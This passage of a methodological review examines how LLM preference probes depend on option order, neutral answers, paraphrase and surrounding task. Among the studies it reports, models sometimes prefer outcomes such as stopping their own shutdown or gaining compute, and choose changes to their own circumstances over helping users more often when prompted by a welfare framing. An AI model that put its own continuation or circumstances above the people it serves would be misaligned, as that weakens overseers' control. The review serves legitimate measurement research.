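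The other main finding is that the lean toward the first option reversed as the options got worse, which is harder to reconcile with a simple placeholder. At temperature 1, GPT-4o mini chose the first colour 98% of the time in the most attractive pair and 21% of the time in the harshest. With CVs, it went from always choosing the first of two excellent candidates to always choosing the second of two weak ones. The colour prompt contained no letters, so a habit of answering "A" can't explain the reversal with colours. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the same pattern with colours, falling from 91% to 2%.

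The direction of order bias also varies in newer models. Blumer and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini chose the first option 51% of the time with baby names but only 39% of the time with fictional cities. A model could still have a different tie-breaking habit for each kind of question, but that would make it much harder for researchers to interpret the habit as "no preference".

Another way to separate indifference from bias is to make one option slightly better. A model that is exactly indifferent between a car and $3,000 should take $3,100 over the car in either order. If a model answers "A" in both orders at $3,000 and again at $4,000, yet prefers $4,000 to $3,000, then "A" can't mean exact indifference, because the car can't be worth the same as both sums. Mazeika and colleagues report only three amounts, so the range over which GPT-4o always answered "A" could be very narrow or almost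 $9,000 wide. A wide range would suggest a strong bias toward "A", or that the model compares cars and cash only roughly. For outcomes without a price, researchers could use the seven-step ladders that Ajayi and colleagues built.

Both sides find order effects mainly where options are close, and a benchmark by Lech Mazur (2026) fits that pattern. Models judged two lightly edited versions of the same story, and the typical model reversed 45% of its decisive verdicts when the order was swapped. GPT-5.4 reversed 66%. Mazeika and colleagues are probably right that an order effect on one pair is only weak evidence against a model's preferences elsewhere. But they go too far in treating a model's always answering "A" as proof that it values the two options equally.

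### Offering a neutral answer

The most direct test is to add a "no preference" option. If the model picks "A" in both orders of a pair because it is indifferent, it should switch to the new option on that pair and keep its choices on the others.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether adding a neutral answer changes the best-known result from *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o values lives in different countries unequally. They asked the model to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, for every pair of 11 countries, three times in each order. One version of the question had a four-point scale, from "strongly prefer Option A" to "strongly prefer Option B". The other added "no preference" as a midpoint.

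GPT-4o ranked the countries on the four-point scale, but on the five-point scale it chose "no preference" every time, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

Option order alone can't explain the ranking on the four-point scale. Each country appears equally often as Option A and as Option B, so a model that always answered "somewhat prefer Option A" would also give every country 0.50. GPT-4o therefore favours some countries, but only when it has to choose.

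The size of Khan and colleagues' scores can't be compared with the original exchange rates, because Khan and colleagues averaged ratings of one life against one life, whereas Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to choices involving different numbers of lives. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the ten-to-one ratios were too high, but it does show that the claim of unequal valuation depends on withholding a neutral answer. Zhou and Ackerman also used forced choices when they found that newer models rank countries, so their result may also depend on the lack of a neutral answer.

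One reply is that the neutral answer is itself an artefact of training. Developers train models to avoid taking sides on sensitive subjects, and "no preference" is the safe answer when a model is asked whose life matters more. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of taste in films, defends forced choices by arguing that they get past this trained neutrality.

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for that reply. It reports tests of social bias on 19 open models, including recent ones such as Qwen 3.6 35B. When the models were given a neutral option, they chose between the other options less often, but the choices they still made were heavily skewed. Choices were also skewed when models claimed to be choosing at random or were instructed to do so. A model can therefore give many neutral answers and still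 be biased. The neutral answers aren't necessarily hiding a bias, though, because the model may have preferences only on the pairs where it still makes a choice. In GPT-4o's answers about countries, there were no remaining choices to check for skew.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. The researchers compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with the models' forced choices in detailed dilemmas. When the questions about values also offered "equally important" and "it depends", models chose one of these 48% to 100% of the time. The researchers discarded those answers and ranked the values using the rest. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation with the choices in the dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

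Discarding the neutral answers improved the rankings, which suggests that many of the forced answers about abstract values were close to noise. If the neutral answers had concealed strong preferences, discarding them should have made the rankings worse. It is still unknown whether the same holds for lives in different countries, where models have more reason to be guarded.

Two additions to Khan and colleagues' design would help show whether neutral answers reflect a lack of preference. The first is a positive control, such as a choice between saving one person from Kenya and saving a hundred from France. A model that answers "no preference" even then is avoiding the question. The second is to vary the position of the neutral answer. It was always number 3 in their prompt, so a habit of choosing the middle of a scale would have produced the same unanimous result.

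### Scales, reasons and free text

Khan and colleagues also tested format changes that should make no difference. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, such as how important religion is in one's life. In one comparison they reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important". In another they asked for the text of the answer instead of its number. Both changes shifted the answers, often by more than the typical difference between people in different countries.

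In a second experiment, models judged job applicants' cover letters. GPT-4o had rewritten each letter in two contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, along six cultural dimensions. The researchers then varied how they asked for the rating:

- Changing the scale from four to five or six points shifted the ratings on five of the six dimensions, though only slightly.
- Rating each letter alone, instead of comparing the two, made a difference on three.
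- Asking for two or three sentences of reasons also made a difference on three, with a particularly large shift between long-term and short-term styles.
- Casting the model as a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant made a difference on three.

The result about reasons is hard to interpret because the prompt told models to reason before giving a rating, but its template put the rating first. A model that followed the template would have justified a rating it had already given. The change of role is also less trivial than the other changes, since a coach and a rival applicant might reasonably look for different things.

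The models in these experiments, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, date from 2024 and early 2025, and their developers have since retired or superseded them. The same is true of the three main models in Yin and colleagues' study. Newer models may handle a reversed scale better, but this needs to be tested.

*Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences?* (Gambee, 2026) compared two answer formats, using GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models chose between 12 tasks. Ten came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, of which five were pleasant, such as writing a short poem, and five were harmful, such as designing a lethal virus. The other two were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". In one condition, the models answered in free text, and a second model identified which task they had chosen. In the other, the software accepted only one of the listed options as an answer.

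Gambee turned the choices into ratings, with "Do nothing" set to zero. Every task's rating had the same sign in both formats and for both models, so a task that a model rated above doing nothing in one format also rated above it in the other. The ratings differed in size, sometimes by more than chance would explain, partly because both models often refused, in free text, to choose between two harmful tasks. Haiku once replied that it had no "hidden preferences between bad options".

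The matching signs are only weak evidence that the formats agree, because almost any method should separate poems from bioweapons. The different sizes may also be less of a problem than they seem, because a format that makes a model more decisive moves all of its ratings further from zero, even if their order stays the same. Checking whether the five pleasant tasks rank in the same order under both formats would be more informative.

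Some researchers measure the probabilities that the model gives to "A" and "B" as its first word instead of using its written answer. *From Retrieval to Weights* cites earlier findings that the more probable letter often differs from the answer the model writes, especially in models worse at following instructions. Written answers also changed less when researchers reordered the options.

### Rules for designing a probe

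1. Ask about every pair in both orders and publish the two results separately. Report how often the model picked the same position both times, so that readers can see how far the averages could have moved from 0.5.
2. Vary the labels independently of the order. Two orders and two ways of assigning the labels make four prompts per pair. With long lists of outcomes, random identifiers do the same job more cheaply.
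3. Run the same pairs with and without a neutral option. Include some pairs with an obvious answer, change where the neutral option appears, and count "equal", "it depends" and refusals separately.
4. Don't call a pair tied because 20 answers split evenly. Detecting a true rate of 55% takes up to about 800 answers, so for most pairs it is cheaper to improve one option slightly and see whether the model then picks it in both orders.
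5. Repeat part of the study in free text. If the model refuses there, report the forced answer as what it chooses when it can't refuse.

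## How can a probe be made to survive paraphrase?

Two researchers who agree on the order of the options, the labels and the answer format will still word the question differently. If the model has a stable preference, both should get the same answer. Researchers can't guarantee that result, and if they try out wordings and keep only those that give the same answer, they learn nothing about the model. They can instead build the probe from many wordings, chosen before anyone sees the answers, so that agreement among the answers is informative.

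Early results were mixed. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) found that paraphrasing the prompt changed models' answers to a political questionnaire. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore et al., 2024) found that large models were fairly consistent across paraphrases and translations, especially on uncontroversial topics.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested the effect of wording by refitting the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after translating the questions, adding typing errors and odd punctuation, and rephrasing the question. As with the new option labels, the refitted utilities correlated strongly with the originals.

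That rules out a ranking that depends entirely on one prompt, but it is weak evidence about close calls, because the outcomes on the list differ so widely, from kayaks to asteroids. Suppose the true utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and each wording adds a random shift to every outcome's utility, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The utilities from two wordings would then correlate at 0.92, but two outcomes whose true utilities are 0.2 apart would be ranked in opposite orders 43% of the time. A paraphrase check should therefore count changed answers pair by pair.

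### The procedure

Suppose the claim is that a model would rather write a short poem than repair a spreadsheet.

1. State the claim precisely. "The model usually chooses the poem" is a claim about direction, and "it chooses the poem at least 80% of the time" is a claim about strength. A paraphrase can break the second without touching the first.
2. List what has to stay fixed. Here that means the two tasks, how long they take, who wants them done, the order of the options and the instruction on how to answer. "Repair a spreadsheet" can become "fix a spreadsheet", but not "sort out somebody's messy spreadsheet", which makes the task sound worse.
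3. Write many variants, some close to the original and some with nearly every word changed. Several people or models should write them, since one writer's habits would otherwise run through the whole set.
4. Have judges compare each variant with the original and reject any that change the meaning. The judges must not see the tested models' answers, because it is easy to find fault with a paraphrase that gave an inconvenient result. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), which paraphrases questions that test models for stereotypes, the researchers used both human annotators and automated checks to validate their method.
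5. Repeat the original wording many times to get the retest baseline. The flip rate of a paraphrase is the share of its answers that differ from the model's usual answer to the original, and only the excess over the baseline is due to the wording.
6. Add a positive control that reverses the meaning, such as swapping which task is long and tedious.
7. Analyse the results by paraphrase, not by answer.

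The last step is easy to skip, because repeats cost almost nothing and good paraphrases take work. But a hundred answers to one wording are a hundred pieces of evidence about that wording and only one about wording in general. Suppose there are K paraphrases with R repeats each, and a share ρ of the variation in answers comes from differences between paraphrases. The answers are then worth about

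KR / (1 + (R − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, asking ten paraphrases 100 times each is worth about 92 independent answers. Asking 100 paraphrases ten times each takes the same number of queries and is worth about 526.

### Fifty medical dilemmas

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, carried out most of this procedure. They put together 50 medical cases, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will, each with two defensible recommendations. They then estimated from a model's choices how much weight it gives to four values, including the patient's autonomy and the avoidance of harm.

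For the paraphrase test, GPT-5.2 split each case into neutral background and the phrases that bear on a value, such as a statement of what the patient wants. The researchers generated ten paraphrases of each phrase at five intensities, from a fifth of the words changed to all of them. They replaced one phrase at a time and left the rest of the case unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered each version ten times at temperature 1.

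The average flip rate stayed below 9% at every intensity of paraphrase, against a retest baseline of 3%. As a positive control, the researchers reversed a phrase's meaning, so that a patient who had preferred treatment A now preferred treatment B, which raised the flip rate to 23%. Flips became slightly more common as more words changed, but the trend explained less than 0.3% of the variation.

A rise from 3% to nearly 9% would still be almost a threefold increase. Chandak and colleagues used a rank-based test and found no significant difference between the baseline and the paraphrases as a group. Such a test can miss a few cases that flip almost completely while the rest don't change, so it would help to know in how many cases the majority answer changed.

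Part of the rise may also come from the baseline calculation, which defined the usual answer as the majority among repeats of the original, then measured how often those same repeats departed from it. If a model recommends one option 60% of the time, about 32% of the answers in a batch of ten repeats will go against the batch's own majority (leaving out ties). Ten fresh repeats of the identical text will go against that majority about 44% of the time, because the first batch's majority is sometimes the option the model recommends less often. A paraphrase that had no effect would therefore appear to cause flips. Using one batch to find the usual answer and another to measure the baseline removes the problem.

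Each reversal changed only one phrase, and a doctor can have other reasons for the same recommendation, which may explain why the 23% for reversals looks low for a positive control. After subtracting the 3% baseline, paraphrase moved the answers at most 30% as far as reversing a value did, since (9 − 3) / (23 − 3) = 0.30. Before collecting data, researchers should decide how large a share they will tolerate.

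Chandak and colleagues do not describe any screening of their paraphrases. A generator that has to change every word of a phrase will probably sometimes change its meaning, which would add flips. So the models may be steadier than these figures suggest.

### Screening the paraphrases

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) screened more carefully in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*. They studied choices such as whether to deal first with a healthy Labrador standing in five centimetres of clean water or an e-book reader that has just fallen in beside it, when the second will stay in the water for another minute. Four human raters always chose the object first. All nine models sometimes chose the animal or person first, although the animal or person was at little risk.

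To test whether this depended on the wording, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite each of the 285 prompts once. They told it to keep the setting, the numbers, the physical facts and the order of the two actions, and to add no hazards or moral rules. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, independently judged whether each rewrite kept the original's meaning and the constraints of the task, was natural English and really changed the wording. The researchers excluded a rewrite if either model objected on any point, regardless of how the tested models had answered. That left 262 matched prompts. The researchers read 50 of them and found no changes of meaning.

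Four models answered every accepted rewrite four times. The table shows how often they dealt with the person or animal first.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.0 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

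All four intervals include zero, so Li and colleagues detected no reliable shift. For Jev, though, the data are compatible with a fall of 22 points, so the result is too uncertain to call stable. The intervals are wide because the researchers resampled the 34 underlying scenes instead of the 262 prompts. That was the right choice, since many prompts differ only in the breed of dog.

These figures are also averages over prompts. If a rewrite made a model switch from the dog to the e-book reader on 30 prompts, and from the e-book reader to the dog on 30 others, the overall rate would not change. A flip rate for each prompt would reveal the switches, but it would need a retest baseline. Li and colleagues reused earlier answers to the original prompts instead of collecting new ones.

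Several smaller things changed along with the wording. One model classified the answers to the rewrites, while a panel of models had classified most of the answers to the originals. GLM 5.3 Flash was both a judge and a tested model, so it may have approved rewrites that it happens to read the same way as the originals. The published example of a rewrite also mentions a watercolour before the dog, reversing the original order. If the answer had changed, it would have been unclear whether the wording or the order was responsible.

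As a positive control, ten reversed prompts put the person or animal in greater danger. In one, a cat fell from a high balcony towards stone while a porcelain cup fell towards a padded box. All nine models chose the person or animal at least 85% of the time in these prompts. Jev, which had put the low-risk subject first in 79% of its answers, also chose the cup every time when a rubber ball replaced the cat. Its answers evidently reflect the physical facts, even though it often gets the risk wrong in the main scenes.

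Li and colleagues also used paraphrase to separate the effect of changing a text's wording from the effect of changing its meaning. In one experiment, the model dots3-note-prev stated how much risk each side faced, then chose the side with more at stake 97% of the time. This fell to 91% when the researchers paraphrased its risk statements, and to 82% when they removed any indication of which side was at greater risk. About 6 points of the total drop of nearly 16 came from changing the words, but without the paraphrase the researchers would have attributed the whole drop to the change in meaning.

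### When the answer is an amount

A paraphrase can leave most choices unchanged and still greatly change a price calculated from them. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had three models choose between hotel rooms on a user's behalf. The 240 pairs of rooms differed in price, view, floor, access to the hotel club and other features. The researchers estimated each feature's weight in a model's choices, then divided it by the weight on price to get the amount the model would pay for that feature.

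Suppose a harbour view adds 0.5 to a room's utility and every extra HK$1,000 subtracts 1. The model would then pay up to HK$500 for the view. If a paraphrase halves the weight on price but doesn't change the weight on the view, the model would pay up to HK$1,000, though it may still pick the same room in most pairs.

Reusens and colleagues tried three paraphrases, each with the rooms in both orders. The values the models put on room features barely changed for Gemini 3.1 Pro, varied more for GPT-4o and varied most for Llama 3.3 70B, which sometimes gave a harbour view or club access a negative value. Even with the original wording, swapping the order of the rooms cut Llama's price for the view from HK$511 to HK$193 and raised GPT-4o's from HK$116 to HK$365. When values are this unstable, a researcher can conclude little from the spread across paraphrases without knowing how much they vary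 when the wording stays the same.

The amounts moved even more when the researchers changed the length of a description. When they cut the explanation that club access includes breakfast and evening cocktails, all three models' prices for it fell by almost half. When they added famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the harbour view, its price nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two. Neither change is a paraphrase, because each changed the facts the models were given. A traveller who didn't know the club included breakfast would also pay less for it. The researchers treat the price changes as a weakness that hotels could exploit, which it may be, but testing whether length alone matters would require a longer description with no new facts.

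### Answers that flip and answers that go missing

Other experiments found models less steady. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) asked five models 200 opinion questions, with five paraphrases of each, and allowed only "Yes", "No" or "Neither". For the three steadiest models, about 90% of answers matched the majority answer to the same question. Even at that rate, if the other 10% were spread evenly, half of the questions would have one paraphrase that changed the answer.

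Raw agreement also flatters a model that says "Yes" to nearly everything. If it says "Yes" 90% of the time regardless of the question, two of its answers will match 82% of the time by chance. Alhetelah and Ahmad therefore also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

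Kappa was 0.67 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. In the example above, 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.44.

Some of these flips may be reasonable. One question asks whether higher education should be free for students, and one of its paraphrases asks whether it would be "fair to make university education accessible without financial burden". Someone who favours grants for poorer students but opposes free tuition for all could answer no to the first and yes to the second. One person checked the paraphrases and altered about 7% of them, but a second judge might have rejected more.

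In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) reworded yes/no questions using synonyms, antonyms and agreement-seeking phrases of two strengths. Many models answered "Yes" more often when the question invited agreement, and they were especially inconsistent when an antonym replaced a word. Some of these tendencies were already present after pretraining.

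Replacing a key word with its antonym should reverse the model's answer. A model that answers "Yes" to "Would you enjoy writing this poem?" should answer "No" to "Would you dislike writing this poem?", whereas a model with a habit of saying "Yes" will answer "Yes" to both. Antonyms are therefore a good addition to any yes/no probe, provided the researcher reverses the scoring. Agreement-seeking phrases, as in "You'd enjoy writing this poem, wouldn't you?", also indicate which answer the user hopes for, so they belong in a separate test of whether the model goes along with the user.

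Rewording a prompt can also stop a model from answering in the requested format. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, tested five compact models on 150 queries, each with five variants. When the task called for a bare label or a single choice, about 78% of the responses to the variants contained no usable label, even at temperature zero. The models tended to reply in conversational prose instead, and task type predicted this better than model choice did.

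Missing answers can look like a changed preference. Suppose a model chooses the poem over the other task in 70 out of 100 answers. After a rewording, it still chooses the poem 70 times, but 40 of those answers are enthusiastic paragraphs that the scoring software can't read. The poem's score falls from 70% to 50% if the researcher drops the unreadable answers, or counts them as half a vote for each task, as Zhou and Ackerman did with unclear replies. It is safer to keep the answer instruction word for word in every variant, have a second model read any prose replies, and report how many answers are missing for each wording.

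### Why the studies disagree

One difference between the experiments is the models they tested. Chandak and colleagues tested three of the leading models of early 2026, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also the steadiest model in the hotel experiment. The least steady models in the other experiments, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, are much older.

The difficulty of the questions matters at least as much. Suppose a rewording cuts the preferred option's lead by half a point. At temperature 1, an option that leads by 3 points falls from 95% to 92%, a small change that would be hard to notice. An option that leads by 0.2 points falls from 55% to 43%, which flips the majority answer. A set of questions with many near-ties will therefore make any model look sensitive to wording.

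The medical cases divided the 25 doctors who answered them, but few were close for the models. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither recommendation got more than 70% of the doctors' votes. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. Disagreement among people is therefore a poor guide to which questions will be close for a model. The model's retest baseline on each question is a better guide. Researchers should report flip rates separately for close and clear cases.

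Paraphrases also differ in how much they change the original. Chandak and colleagues changed one phrase in a long case, while Alhetelah and Ahmad rewrote an entire one-sentence question. Both changes are milder than changing the surrounding task, which can give the model new reasons to choose differently.

### Paraphrase and reframing

Two logically equivalent descriptions can draw attention to different facts. "A 60% chance of success" and "a 40% chance of not succeeding" describe the same odds, but switching between them changes the frame. A result that holds across any number of paraphrases within one frame may not hold when the frame changes.

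Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested both kinds of change. They asked seven models for advice on risky decisions, such as putting $8,000 of savings into a friend's startup, and gave the odds either of a good outcome or of not getting one. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The frame changed the answer in 32% of cases. Only 0.6% were switches between "yes" and "no", and all the other changes were into or out of "uncertain", so a probe that forced a choice might have missed most of the effect.

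The researchers then rewrote 32 of the scenarios by hand in a more conversational style, and two of the researchers checked that the facts had stayed the same. Three models answered both versions, three times each, and rated the risk of each decision from 1 to 5. Their ratings averaged 0.363 points higher in the loss frame, with both the original templates and the rewrites. The frame changed the recommendation in 36.8% of cases with the templates and 34.2% with the rewrites. Repeating an identical rewritten prompt changed it only 7.1% of the time.

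The framing effect therefore persisted across paraphrases. If Zhang and colleagues had used only the gain frame, the advice might have stayed the same across paraphrases, hiding its dependence on how they expressed the odds. The same doubt applies to Zhou and Ackerman's rankings of people and animals, because all their outcomes are rescues. Paraphrasing a rescue would not show whether a model gives the same ranking when it chooses who dies.

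It is less clear that a model should ignore the frame when it is giving advice. A person who mentions the 40% chance of failure may be worried about it, and a good adviser might take that worry into account. This is a weaker reason for the model's answer to change with the frame when a researcher asks which of two outcomes the model itself prefers, because the wording then gives no information about anyone's wishes.

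Stating both probabilities in the same sentence reduced the rate of changed recommendations to 6.7%, about the same as with repetition alone, and the average difference in risk ratings disappeared. This is a good way to get consistent advice, but for a study of preferences it is better to use the combined wording alongside the two separate frames. On its own, the combined wording would hide that the model's answer depends on which probability it is given.

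## Do preferences hold when the surrounding task changes?

The paraphrases in these experiments didn't change the model's task, which was usually to answer a direct question. In ordinary use, models make many choices as part of a larger task, called the deployment context. For example, a user who asks for an article on the world's most interesting cultures hasn't asked which country the model prefers, but the model still has to decide which culture to put first.

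### Five writing tasks

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave models the same pairs of options in five contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a vlog script, and a neutral context with only the question. In the writing contexts, a line before the options named the task, and a line after them told the model to reason within it. The model then wrote up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing A or B. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw every pair in both orders and made over 1.2 million choices in total.

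In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were subjective, such as which country has better vibes, and two, democracy and life expectancy, were factual. For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether each pair of contexts produced the same answers, a total of 300 comparisons. The answers shifted significantly in 37% of them, compared with about 5% expected by chance if context made no difference.

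Paraphrasing had a much smaller effect than changing the context. On Llama 70B, changing the context shifted 22 of 60 comparisons (37%), paraphrasing shifted 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the temperature shifted 8 of 150 (5%). The paraphrase figure comes from one model and few comparisons, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 27%.

Each comparison drew on thousands of choices, enough to detect a small shift, so the 37% does not show how many answers changed. The gap between the average ranks of countries in the Global North and the Global South gives a better sense of size. It would be 7.5 places if every northern country ranked above every southern one. Between contexts, this gap moved by an average of 1.9 places on subjective traits and 0.4 on factual ones.

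The factual traits are also a useful baseline, because which country has the higher life expectancy isn't a matter of preference. Yet 31% of the factual comparisons shifted, against 40% of the subjective ones. Some of the context effect must therefore come from something other than preference, perhaps less careful reasoning in some contexts. The North–South gap moved more on subjective traits, which is better evidence that context affects preferences too.

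Compared with their averages, all five models leaned further towards the Global South in the vlog script and further towards the Global North in the neutral context. The neutral question therefore doesn't give a midpoint between contexts, although most preference studies ask only neutral questions.

### Rankings and exchange rates

The second experiment fitted utilities to 50 outcomes separately in each context. The overall ranking was similar across contexts, with an average pairwise rank correlation of 0.96. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. The table lists the shifts by type of outcome.

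| Type of outcome | Example | Comparisons that shifted | Average change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 100 elephants saved | 34% | 3.1 |
| Human life | One death averted in a particular region | 24% | 2.9 |
| The model itself | Its shutdown stopped | 22% | 2.7 |
| Money | Receiving or owing $1 million | 20% | 2.1 |
| AI agency | An AI gains 100 specialised chips | 19% | 2.7 |
| World events | Nuclear war | 7% | 1.4 |

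Trhlik and colleagues conclude that context matters most where a judgement has little objective basis. Another possible explanation is that some of these outcomes have similar utilities. The 14 human-life outcomes each involve averting a death or adding a year of life in one of seven regions. If a model values them almost equally, a tiny change in utility can move one of them several places in the ranking, whereas no other outcome is that close in utility to nuclear war.

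A shift can still matter when the choice was close, though. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing the vlog script and for none in the other contexts. A safety test that used only the neutral question would have missed this.

Exchange rates between outcomes also changed across contexts. The researchers calculated these rates by setting the utility of "no change" to zero in every context and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged over the models. Between two contexts, the rate typically changed by a factor of 1.55.

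This ratio can exaggerate a change in preference. Suppose outcome A has a utility of 2 in both contexts, while B has a utility of 0.1 in the first and 0.2 in the second. The ratio halves from 20 to 10, but if all the variances are 1, the model's rate of choosing A over B falls only from 91% to 90%. Estimation error also inflates the figure, because the largest of five noisy ratios will exceed the smallest even when context has no effect. Splitting the answers from a single context into five batches and calculating the same figure would show how much of the 2.47 is noise.

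### Irrelevant text and a task in progress

Mazeika and colleagues had already found that preferences changed little when the preference question followed a software-engineering log containing code, a description of a bug and the model's fix. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly with those from the question asked on its own.

They also revealed the log in ten stages and tracked the utilities of seven outcomes. For GPT-4o mini, the slopes of the trend lines ranged from −0.06 to 0.07. If those are changes per stage, the outcome with the steepest slope gained about 0.6 in utility over the whole log. With variances of 1, that gain would raise the probability of the model choosing it from 50% to 67%.

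The two studies are compatible because the surrounding text plays a different role in each. In the software test, the model is asked the question after it has finished the fix, and the code has no bearing on whether to save a child from a terminal illness. In the writing tasks, the choice is part of the piece, so the answer has to suit its readers and its speaker. A speechwriter who pauses work to answer a survey will probably give their usual answers, but may choose quite differently when picking examples for a client's speech.

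The vlog script is the clearest case, because the "I" in the script is the user who will read it aloud. A model that favours the Global South there may be guessing what vloggers say. Testers could check this by letting the model finish the script and then asking it the neutral question, as in the software test.

### Who asks, and how

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested whether preferences hold when the task stays the same and only the person asking changes (a system card is a developer's report on a new model). Models chose between a change to their own circumstances, such as gaining the ability to end conversations, and being mildly helpful on one occasion, such as saving a user a few hours. The table shows how often they chose the change to their circumstances.

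| Model | Plain question | "We are on the Anthropic model welfare team" | Note that training may make models undervalue their welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59% | 83% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |

The card is inconsistent about which framing produced Mythos Preview's 83% and which produced its 91%, so the order here follows the pattern of the other two models.

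Across 30 versions of each question, with different wordings and option orders, only 8% of Mythos Preview's answers differed from its majority answer. But naming the questioner's team changed the overall rate by 24 points or more.

A model might reasonably answer differently when the questioner can act on the answer. It might also be responding to a hint about the answer the questioner wants, and the note about training is nearly an explicit one. Adding the opposite hint would help separate these explanations. If the welfare team says models tend to overstate their needs and the rate falls just as far, the model is probably following the hint.

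Anthropic also had Mythos Preview rank 3,600 tasks under several framings. The rankings correlated at 0.73 to 0.89 when the question was more casual, when the model learned that other agents would do the leftover tasks, or when it had to pick the more enjoyable or engaging task. The correlation fell to 0.48 when the model had to pick the more helpful task. This works as a positive control because a different question produced a different ranking.

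A user's tone also affects some models' preferences. According to Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, earlier models avoided tasks that a user presented coldly or contemptuously, but Sonnet 5 did not.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which followed in September, reports a related test in which automated interviewers led the model in a positive or negative direction. Mythos 5.1's average rating of its own circumstances differed by 0.69 points between the two directions, on a seven-point scale. Anthropic describes this as robust, but the model's usual average was 4.41, which is 0.41 above neutral. If both interviewers moved it equally far, the negative one lowered it to about 4.07, barely above neutral.

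A change of framing can also remove the reason for a preference. Cook (2025), in a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, had models play games in which one player divides a sum with another. Most models favoured equal splits, and their aversion to inequality was stronger than that of people in similar experiments. When the framing masked the social context, the models moved towards maximising the payoff. But an aversion to inequality applies only when somebody else is involved, so this shift may not be evidence against it. Assigning the models personas changed their choices less than masking the social context did.

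### Are newer models steadier?

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stability (giving the same answer despite trivial changes) from consistency (behaving the same way across different kinds of decision). It found that the leading models of 2026 tend to be more stable, more consistent and closer to risk-neutral than older ones.

In their stability test, a model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens in a game and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The model's certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which it is indifferent between the two. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so a cautious model switches to the sure amount well below 10. Among the full-size OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. GPT-5.6 is effectively risk-neutral, since a model that gambles when offered 9 tokens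 but accepts 10 has a switching point of about 9.5.

Swapping the order of the options made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. It moved Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 0.95 tokens, and showing all the sure amounts together instead of separately moved it by 1.46. (The text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, apparently by mistake, because higher numbers mean less stability on this measure.)

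Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are steadier because they increasingly calculate expected values and choose the larger one. That disposition may well be a stable preference about risk, but it is weak evidence about choices where there is nothing to calculate, such as which country has better vibes. Many of the leading models were also surprisingly insensitive to the stakes, including legal constraints. This consistency may be a fault, since a legal constraint ought to affect the choice.

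The trend seems to conflict with the country experiment, where the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was the most sensitive to context and the weakest, Llama 8B, was the least. Sensitivity might rise with capability on subjective questions and fall on numerical ones. But the main exceptions in the risk benchmark were also Claude models. Opus 5 was more sensitive to the type of decision, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. The difference could instead come from how Anthropic trains its models.

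### Drift between versions

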